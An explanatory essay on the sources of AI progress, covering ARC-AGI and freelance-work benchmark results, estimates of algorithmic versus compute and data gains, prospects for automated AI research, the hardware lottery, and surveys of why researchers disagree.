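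Chollet's approach has some independent support. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that searches for short rules without using a neural network. It solved 13% of a public ARC-AGI-2 set, using 30 seconds on an ordinary processor per puzzle. When they combined it with the previous year's winning network, it scored 32% on the competition's ranking.

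Most people who expect current methods to be enough work at the laboratories that use them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that models need vastly more data than people. He suggested that their training falls between evolution and a person's own learning, which would make the comparison with a child misleading. He expected training on a wide range of tasks, together with long contexts, to close most or all of the gap with people, perhaps even if continual learning remains unsolved. His colleague Sholto Douglas had said in 2025 that current algorithms could automate most office work if developers collected enough data on each job.

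Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to build a system by March 2028 that could do AI research on its own. He expected to get there by further improving the company's methods and letting models think for much longer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was less sure, and said in January 2026 that one or two more breakthroughs might be needed, possibly including continual learning.

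Zador's calculation shows that a trained model contains far more information than a genome, which weakens Amodei's comparison with evolution. But Amodei's forecast does not depend on that comparison, because an inefficient method can still produce a very capable system. AlphaGo Zero, for example, needed millions of games to learn what a professional learns from thousands. Both sides agree that models learn inefficiently and will keep improving, so they mainly disagree about where the improvement will stop.

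### Learning unfamiliar games

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out the goal and how each game works by playing. People can solve all of them. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, which at the time was good evidence for Chollet's view.

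Part of the trouble was memory, because the official set-up let a model carry forward only the notes it wrote. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol could also keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when the context filled up, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score with its own notes only | Score when it keeps its reasoning |
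|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | below 1% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It wrote the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan. So after its enormous training, the model learned these games from less experience than people did, which is close to what Chollet meant by intelligence.

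AI systems have scored well on the ARC-AGI tests without a new kind of learning or a very large machine. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on a public ranking with one graphics card, nine hours and no internet access. The system did not train on the test games, but it saved files of the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had rejected and useful pieces of code. Faisal reports that the best score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

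These results are strong evidence against the claim that models cannot learn anything unfamiliar. They are weaker evidence against Byrnes's argument, because a game's rules fit easily into a model's context and a player can master them in one sitting. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version early in 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

### Doing paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as architectural plans, animations and data analysis. On average, the freelancers took 29 hours and charged $633 per project. An AI system receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The system's score is the share of projects where it meets that standard.

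| Date | System | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last two rows come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year, and no laboratory announced a new method of learning of the kind Sutskever or Sutton have in mind. The setup changed along with the models. 新智元 reported in July that the newer systems included a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction, and that Fable 5 could spend $150 on each project while the others could spend $50.

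新智元 also reported that projects which took people longer were not generally harder for the models. If the main obstacle were that models can't retain what they learn, we would expect them to do worse on long projects. But the index is a poor test of continual learning. Each project comes with everything the worker needs, and Mazeika and colleagues left out any that required dealing with people along the way. The index also doesn't include work like a freelancer's tenth job for the same client, when they know what the client dislikes.

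Work inside an organisation depends more on such knowledge. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the requirements on average. In an earlier, smaller test, an Epoch researcher found that AI failed every task he gave it from his job.

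## How much of the progress in language models came from each ingredient?

Between 2020 and 2026, language models went from writing short news stories to completing some paid freelance projects. Over the same years, developers increased compute and improved both their methods and the training text. Researchers have tried to separate these contributions by fitting formulas to the results of published models and by training old and new kinds of model side by side.

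### Compute-equivalent gain

Most of these studies measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain score and a new method needs 25, the gain is 4.

The gain from a new method can change with the size of the training run. Suppose two methods both make 8 mistakes per page with one unit of compute. The old method's mistakes halve with every hundredfold increase in compute, while the new method's halve with every tenfold increase.

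| Mistakes per page | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

The new method is a scale-dependent improvement. It would seem useless to a laboratory that tried it with one unit of compute, but its advantage over the old method would grow in larger runs, even if the laboratory made no further algorithmic improvements.

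### Eight months

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They compared the models' loss, the average penalty for failing to predict the next word, on standard texts such as Wikipedia articles. Their formula is roughly:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. They then let each parameter and each word of text count for more over time, and attributed this growth to better methods. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two kinds of growth multiply. If better methods doubled the value of both a parameter and a word every 16 months, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every eight months.

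They estimated a doubling time of eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put the total gain at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The two estimates agree only roughly, since a 22,000-fold gain would take about nine and a half years at that pace, rather than 11.

Training compute grew even more, about ten-million-fold. Because these factors multiply, researchers usually compare them on a logarithmic scale, which counts tenfold increases. Compute had seven tenfold increases and the efficiency of methods had a little over four, so compute accounts for about 60% of the combined growth. In Epoch AI's earlier, similar study of vision models, the two had roughly equal shares.

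The formula attributes to better methods whatever progress model size and data do not explain, so it must measure the effects of size and data correctly. Parker Whitfill argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that it may not, because it treats all laboratories as equally skilled in any given year. If laboratories with little text worked harder to get the most out of it, large collections of text would look less useful than they are, and the formula would attribute too much of the progress to better methods.

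Whitfill first estimated, roughly, that the formula overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. If that correction applied to the whole result, the compute needed would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

### Looking for the 22,000

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the improvements that made up this gain. They replaced parts of a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

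With all the tested changes, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Including published estimates for untested changes, such as better training text, brought the total to about 76 times. That left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. No model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted an estimate of the unavoidable loss. A tenfold increase in compute cut the remaining loss by about 19% for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute, as in the table above.

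Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of one other improvement also depends on scale. It concerns how developers divide extra compute between a larger network and more text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of it for a larger network. Under their rule, a developer with a hundred times more compute would train a network 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, or tenfold in this example. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this correction improves efficiency by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴.

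The middle figure, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, is their estimate for a typical notable model of 2023. At that size they reconstructed the total gain as follows:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Tenfold steps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of network size and text | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

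The first two gains, from the scale-dependent changes, multiply to about 1,300, or 3.12 orders of magnitude. That is 88% of the total gain of 3.53 orders of magnitude. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better text or methods they did not test might explain the difference.

The calculation depends on a long extrapolation, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the table. If the difference between the two networks' rates of improvement were up to 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to about 36,000. In every version tested, though, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

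The share could even be too low. Gundlach and colleagues credited the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each word, with a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes two studies that found larger gains, sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one and twentyfold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. In both studies, the gain grew with compute.

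*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) explains how these results could fit the steady eight-month trend. If developers had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and afterwards changed only the size of their training runs, and its advantage over the LSTM had grown tenfold by 2025, a study could record this as seven years of better methods, at 39% a year. One reader objected that a statistical study should be able to distinguish the effect of time from the effect of size, because the published models include small and large ones from the same years. This is true in principle, but compute rose so steadily with time that the two effects are hard to separate.

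### How much came from better text?

Loss on a fixed text is a poor measure of training data quality, because a model trained on excellent textbooks may be no better at predicting ordinary web pages. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His example was Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as the older Llama 2 but does far better on tests. He attributed the improvement mainly to Qwen3's training text, which was larger and much closer to what the tests measure.

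Millidge compared a model like Llama 2 to a child who had wandered in from the jungle, and newer models to a child whose parents had prepared them for the exam since birth. He also saw a return to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Companies again pay specialists for their knowledge, though the specialists now write worked examples instead of rules.

He admitted he had no detailed evidence and proposed a test that would train an old and a new model design on both old and new text, using the same compute. In September 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published such an experiment. It used a model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The earliest collection had about nine billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest was much larger and had been filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a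 model.

The experimenters trained models with every combination of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better text cut the compute needed 12-fold, while six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and the newest text together cut it only about 15-fold, compared with 44-fold if the two gains had multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues had found a similar shortfall in their experiment, where the separate gains multiplied to 21.7 but the combined gain was only 7.9.

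This experiment is the best evidence for Millidge's view, but the largest training runs by 2026 used ten million times more compute than its runs did. Small models have little room for useless material, so careful filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. Many new recipes were also valuable because they kept large training runs from failing, a benefit that small runs can't show. However, the experiment left out synthetic data and the examples that companies buy from experts, so it may have missed much of the recent progress in data.

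The results also depended on the choice of tests. One collection of training text, which included patents, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older web pages, probably because that material does little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

Byrnes also thinks that data explains a lot. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the correct balance of size and text, better learning methods have cut the compute needed less than tenfold since 2018. He checked this against nanochat, the chatbot program that Karpathy found coding models so poor at helping with. It matched the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for about $73, when GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 to train. Byrnes suggested that this 600-fold saving might consist of:

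- 6 times from cheaper hardware
- 5 times from better learning methods
- 2.5 times from programs that use the hardware more efficiently
- 8 times from better text

The four numbers multiply to 600, but so do many other sets of four. Byrnes wrote that he had no experience training language models and had not checked the breakdown closely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits better methods alone with cutting the time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700. So researchers disagree about how much each ingredient contributed, even for one small model.

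Byrnes also warned about counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' rated speed, then buys more chips and uses only 40% because the chips spend so long exchanging data. If its engineers bring the figure back to 60%, they have made training 1.5 times more efficient. But an estimate of compute growth that assumed 60% throughout already includes that gain.

A reader replied that Byrnes relied too heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, who had tested only six improvements, although recent models used dozens of others. Gundlach answered that their study covered the years up to 2023 and that most of the methods the reader listed came later.

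### Epoch AI's review

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. He accepted that Whitfill's objection might be devastating for his earlier estimate. His new best guess was nonetheless that progress was faster than he had estimated, with the compute needed for a given ability falling tenfold each year. He gave an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and 50-fold.

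This covers more than the earlier estimate did, including better data and post-training (the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems). Ho noted that at tenfold a year, the nearly six years of progress from GPT-2 to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would amount to a factor of a million. The two designs did not seem different enough to explain that, so he thought both better data and scale dependence must be important. He wasn't sure that either explanation fully accounted for the gain.

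Some of the gain may also come from compute that the estimates leave out. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. This is a gain of more than thirty times only if we ignore the compute used to train the larger model.

Estimates based on a few models can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain in efficiency gives an implausible gain of about 240 million times a year.

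Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results for 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to measure how much a model improves with extra compute when the method stays the same. The first two generations implied that methods and data improved four- to fivefold a year, and the third implied twentyfold. Averaging the three gave sixfold.

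| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Learning methods since 2018, without the Transformer | about 1.3 times |
| Recipes and texts of each year, combined | Small training runs, 2019 to 2025 | about 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods at the size of typical notable models, 2012 to 2023 | about 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on fixed texts, 2012 to 2023 | about 2.8 times |
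| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 tests | about 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, including data and post-training | about 10 times (2 to 50) |

### Why there is no single division

Even perfect measurements would not give each ingredient one correct share, because the shares depend on the order in which we add the ingredients. In the experiment with yearly recipes and texts, the total gain was 15-fold. If we add the better text first, it brings a 12-fold gain, and the better recipes then multiply that by only 1.25. If we add the recipes first, they bring a 3.7-fold gain, and the text then multiplies that by about 4. On a logarithmic scale, the text's share is 92% in the first case and 52% in the second.

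A common compromise is to average over every possible order, which gives 72% of the credit to the text and 28% to the recipes. Epoch AI divided progress in computer vision this way. The method is fair to each ingredient, but a developer can't use it to work out what would have happened without one of them.

The shares also depend on the baseline. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers would gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but would stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. Both comparisons are correct, but only the second shows a developer who already uses Transformers how much is still to be gained.

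Better methods also help more at larger scales, just as knowing which chess moves to consider sped up a deep search far more than a shallow one. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that about a decade of better methods improved efficiency perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from better chips. For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they estimate that the methods improved efficiency 3,360-fold.

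The 352-fold gain depended on both the Transformer and large training runs, so it makes little sense to credit one over the other. There would have been no gain without the Transformer, and a much smaller one without large training runs. Effective compute, which combines methods and compute in a single measure, does not reflect this because it assumes that better methods help equally at every scale.

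### Could methods keep improving if compute did not?

AI systems already do part of the research that improves them. If they could do all of it, better systems might find better methods, which would produce still better systems. Whether this could continue with a fixed supply of chips depends partly on how much past progress came from methods alone.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the loop would have to be to speed up by itself. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

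1. Research effort and the efficiency of methods have both grown about threefold a year, so doubling the effort has roughly gone with doubling the efficiency.
2. Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, if it helps as much as doubling the training compute.
3. Those 4.5 points must in turn at least double research effort, or progress will slow down. That requires about 15% more research effort for each point.

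In a 2026 survey, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on productivity. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. That is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep rising.

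The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of progress, which is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues used the threefold figure from 2024. With Epoch AI's tenfold figure and no other change, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research spending has also grown faster recently, so this is not a reason to think that the loop is already speeding up.

Scale dependence is the main reason to doubt the second step. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case in which better methods help only up to a limit set by compute. With 10 units of compute, methods of quality 5 produce an ability of 50 and methods of quality 10 produce 100. Methods of quality 20 still produce only 100, so even much better automated researchers could get no further without more chips.

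Researchers may also need large runs to discover such methods, which can look unimpressive in small tests. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 90% of its research compute on experiments and other work outside its final training runs.

Early evidence from automated research is mixed. The evaluation group METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human researchers continued to find more. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

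Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect more from methods alone. He listed 36 improvements used in two leading open models and estimated how much compute their inventors needed. About half would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training used, or with only eight H100 chips. The experiments for the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips.

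His figures leave out failed experiments and later full-scale tests, and the compute used for new methods has been growing by a factor of about two and a half each year. They also count small and large improvements equally. But Barnett and Gundlach's group measured different things. Inventing the Transformer took little compute, yet most of its benefit came only when developers used it in far larger runs. A limit on compute could keep researchers from getting the full benefit of good methods even if they can still find them.

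Researchers have had good reason to prefer methods that work best at large scale, because they expected more chips each year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if the supply of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems would look for ways to get more from runs of the size that supply allowed. Forethought adds that past rates of progress may be a poor guide, because a future laboratory with far larger computers could use methods that nobody can usefully test today. It might therefore make faster progress on a fixed supply than earlier laboratories would have.

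Better data could provide another way round the limit. Ho observed in his review that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data explained this more easily than scale dependence did. Automated researchers could build practice tasks for training, such as copies of websites on which a model learns to book a trip. Ho still thought that a shortage of compute would probably prevent a runaway acceleration. He saw about a 15% chance of the extreme case, in which automated research improves efficiency 100,000-fold in a year.

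Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could test how far research depends on compute by randomly giving their teams different amounts of labour and compute. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

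## Why have researchers who saw the same evidence disagreed?

The evidence supports more than one view of how much hardware, knowledge and algorithms each contributed to progress, so researchers' own experience can influence what they conclude. Perhaps they blame the gap on whatever their own work lacks. Robot vision researchers would then blame slow computers, builders of expert systems would blame missing knowledge, and logicians would blame missing concepts.

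### Did people blame what their own work lacked?

The best-known advocates each emphasized the obstacle they met in their own work. Moravec and McCarthy used the same PDP-10 in the same laboratory, but Moravec waited hours to find out whether a change to his vision program had helped, while McCarthy worked mainly on expressing facts about the world in logic, where the hard part was deciding what to write. Feigenbaum's DENDRAL improved when chemists gave it more rules, and he came to think that knowledge was the bottleneck in general.

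In 2000, Moravec suggested why people in different fields saw the same machine so differently. People are so bad at arithmetic that almost any computer looks powerful beside them. Someone doing a sum uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. A brain surgically rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would calculate about a million times faster than an early computer. Researchers in computer vision had no such reason to think their machines were fast.

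But experience with computer vision or robotics did not lead everyone to emphasise hardware. McCarthy ran the laboratory where Moravec built his vehicle and knew how slow computer vision was, but he still thought that ideas were missing. Papert organised a summer project on computer vision in 1966, yet eleven years later he and Goldstein denied that hardware was the fundamental difficulty. Brooks, who built robots professionally, thought that Sutton gave computing power too much credit.

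Even when researchers' explanations of the gap match the work they do, they may have settled on the explanation first and chosen the work because of it. After his programs AM and Eurisko stalled, Lenat decided that programs knew too little, and only then hired people to write facts down. Hanson said that many researchers had avoided vision and speech because those fields seemed to depend on computer speed.

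Today's researchers do not fit this explanation well either. Universities usually have far less compute than the leading companies, so academics should be more likely to blame a lack of it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from universities such as Stanford. The academics were more sceptical that automated research would lead to explosive progress. That is a different question from which ingredient is missing, but it suggests people with plenty of compute may have more faith in current methods. Believers may be more likely to take jobs at the companies, or employees may have a financial reason to believe. Employees may also have used models that outsiders haven't, in which case the two groups did not see the same evidence.

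### The hardware lottery

A whole field can misjudge a method because of the machines it has. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea that needs different machines may look like a failure until those machines are available.

Hooker's main example is deep neural networks, which by her count the field took about three decades to accept as a promising direction. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, when LeCun combined a convolutional network with backpropagation, a way of working out how much each connection contributed to an error.

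She blames the ordinary processor. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units needs a million multiplications for each example, one per connection. None depends on the result of another, so a suitable machine could do them all at once. An ordinary processor does only a few at a time and has to fetch the numbers from memory through a narrow channel. Graphics chips, designed for video games and films, do many at once. In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

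Specialized chips for neural networks existed by the early 1990s, but few people would pay for them. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Ordinary processors were improving so fast that they could soon overtake a specialized chip.

Symbolic AI, which uses written rules, as MYCIN and Cyc did, happened to fit the available tools better. LISP and Prolog, the field's most popular programming languages until the mid-1990s, suited logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write. According to Hooker, most of the specialised AI machines that engineers built in the 1980s also favoured logic. She argues that this fit partly explains why symbolic AI stayed popular for so long.

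Hooker overstates the case when she writes that ordinary processors could not train networks with several layers. LeCun's 1989 network had several, and Karpathy's reconstruction suggests that better methods alone could have improved it greatly. Better chips also could not have supplied the millions of photographs in ImageNet.

Symbolic AI had suitable tools for decades and still fell far short of its aims. The hardware lottery is therefore better at explaining which ideas researchers pursue than which ones eventually work.

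Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to make them. After neural networks succeeded, companies designed chips around the multiplications these networks need. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the hardware lottery double-edged, because specialised chips speed up the methods they suit, such as Transformers, and may hold back alternatives that could be better in the long run.

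Any particular case is hard to test, as Hooker admits, because nobody can rerun history with different machines. Capsule networks, for example, were meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the chips that had made other networks fast. They may be a good idea that lacks the right chip or just a poor idea.

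Hooker suspected that deep networks had themselves won a lottery, and compared making them ever larger to trying to "build a ladder to the moon". Larger networks have achieved far more since 2020 than this comparison suggests, but a neglected method might have done even better.

### What researchers said in surveys

In a 2012–2013 survey published by PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied, and they could choose several approaches. No approach was chosen by a majority. Cognitive science came first with 48%, and others included neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%), large datasets (36%), methods that nobody yet knew (33%) and logic-based systems (21%). The sample was not typical of the field, since 72 of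 the 170 respondents came from a group specifically interested in general AI.

AI Impacts later asked a more precise question in its surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents estimated how much less progress there would have been if the past decade had brought only half as much of some input. At least three rounds included this question, those of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

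AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording. For algorithms, participants imagined "half as much progress", with new insights arriving half as often. For data, they imagined half as much effort put into making training datasets larger and more available. For hardware, they imagined its cost falling by a factor of 5 instead of 20, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. Each participant received three of the five questions at random, so the 333 answers came from only about 111 of the survey's 352 respondents. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had 738 respondents, who also received random subsets of the questions.

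| Input cut by about half | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Answers, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in hardware cost | 50% | 64 | 60% |
| Progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 | 50% |
| Work on training data | 40% | 71 | 50% |
| Funding | 40% | 68 | 35% |
| Researchers' effort | 30% | 71 | 25% |

The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, though most questions went to only some of them. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that respondents thought AI progress would have slowed most if hardware costs had fallen half as much, and least if researchers' effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. But the estimates for the five inputs were fairly close, and Grace and colleagues took this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

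The wording may have favoured hardware. The hardware question gave 75% as an example answer, the question about researchers' effort gave 50%, and the one about algorithms gave none. People's answers often drift towards a number they have just read. In 2023, suspiciously many answers were also 0% or 100%, so some people had probably misunderstood the question.

If hardware, data and algorithms made separate contributions that added up to all progress, the losses from halving each of them should add up to 50%. The median estimates add up to 140% in 2016 and 160% in 2022. Unless respondents misunderstood the question, they probably thought each ingredient was of limited use without the others. That fits the experiments on language models, where the advantage of a better method depended on the size of the training run.

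These surveys did not compare the answers of vision researchers with those of logicians, so we cannot tell from them whether people blamed what their own work lacked. But in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) found that background did affect forecasts. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Seniority and number of citations did not predict the forecasts.

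Expertise in AI does not make someone a good forecaster of it. In a 2023 survey, AI experts' combined forecast was that AI would take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's system settled one of them, the exponent of matrix multiplication, in three years. The respondents probably knew more about the causes of past progress, but they were still guessing about the next decade.

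### How a diagnosis survives failure

When a program fails, someone who blames hardware can ask for a faster computer, someone who blames missing knowledge can ask for more facts, and someone who blames missing ideas can say that one is still missing. Such claims are testable only if their advocates say in advance what should happen and by when. Some did:

| Advocate | Prediction or test | Result | Response |
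|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | A computer would beat David Levy at chess by 1978 | He lost the bet | Said that top-level play without excessive computation needed new ideas |
| Lenat | Cyc would learn by reading from about 1995 | It never did | Raised his estimate of how many facts it needed |
| Moravec | Robots would be able to do almost any simple chore by 2010 | Homes had only simple robot vacuum cleaners | Said in 2026 that AI was developing roughly as he had predicted |
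| Cotra | Transformative AI would become affordable to train in about 2050 | Methods improved much faster than she had assumed | Moved her date to 2040 |
| Chollet | Models would struggle with unfamiliar puzzles and games | They mastered the 2026 games within months | His organisation planned a harder test |

Moravec was unusually specific. In 2000 he wrote that techniques running at 1,000 MIPS would be enough to guide working robots through unfamiliar buildings. His standard for success was six months between serious mistakes, because customers had rejected robots that got stuck or lost after a month. He thought that improving robots step by step could reach human-level intelligence without great theories or insights, since evolution had managed without any. The robots arrived late, which counts against him. His claim about insights is harder to judge, because people can disagree about whether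 the Transformer was a great insight or one more step.

Other claims were too vague to disprove. McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years was too wide to be proved wrong in his lifetime. Sutton wrote that methods that take advantage of computing power work best in the long run, but he did not say how long that is.

Researchers can be right to keep a diagnosis after a failure. In the 1990s, supporters of neural networks could have said that the networks only needed faster computers and more data, and they would have been largely right. Lenat said much the same about Cyc, that it needed more facts, and was wrong. The two positions would have looked alike to outsiders for years, but neural networks improved with more computing power and data, while Cyc did not learn to read as its knowledge base grew.

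### Two people who changed their minds

In *Reflections on 2025*, Samuel Albanie (2025) describes his sudden conversion to what he calls the Compute Theory of Everything. He had spent months at Oxford designing vision networks with carefully chosen built-in assumptions. In early 2021, a simple system that used far more training compute did much better. He walked around a park in shock for an afternoon, and by the end he was convinced. He soon discovered that Moravec had made the case in 1976.

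Albanie thinks engineers are convinced of the power of scale only when they are shocked by what it can do in a field they know "too well to be easily impressed", and that other people's arguments are not enough. In 2025 he saw this happen to colleagues who had been publicly sceptical for two years and then began using AI systems in their daily work. If he is right, researchers can disagree for years simply because scale produces shocking results in some fields before others.

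His experience is good evidence that specialists can overrate their own designs, but weaker evidence that he lost because of compute alone, since systems with much more training compute usually learn from much more data too. He also relies on Moravec's observation that AI progress keeps pace with researchers' access to faster hardware. But algorithms improved over the same decades, and in several of the fields Grace reviewed they contributed about as much as hardware did.

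Ilya Sutskever has moved partway in the opposite direction. After years of showing what scale could do, he said in his 2025 podcast interview that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. His company is looking for new methods, so he has a financial interest in this view, just as the largest laboratories have one in scale. His forecast of 5 to 20 years is narrow enough to check, unlike McCarthy's.
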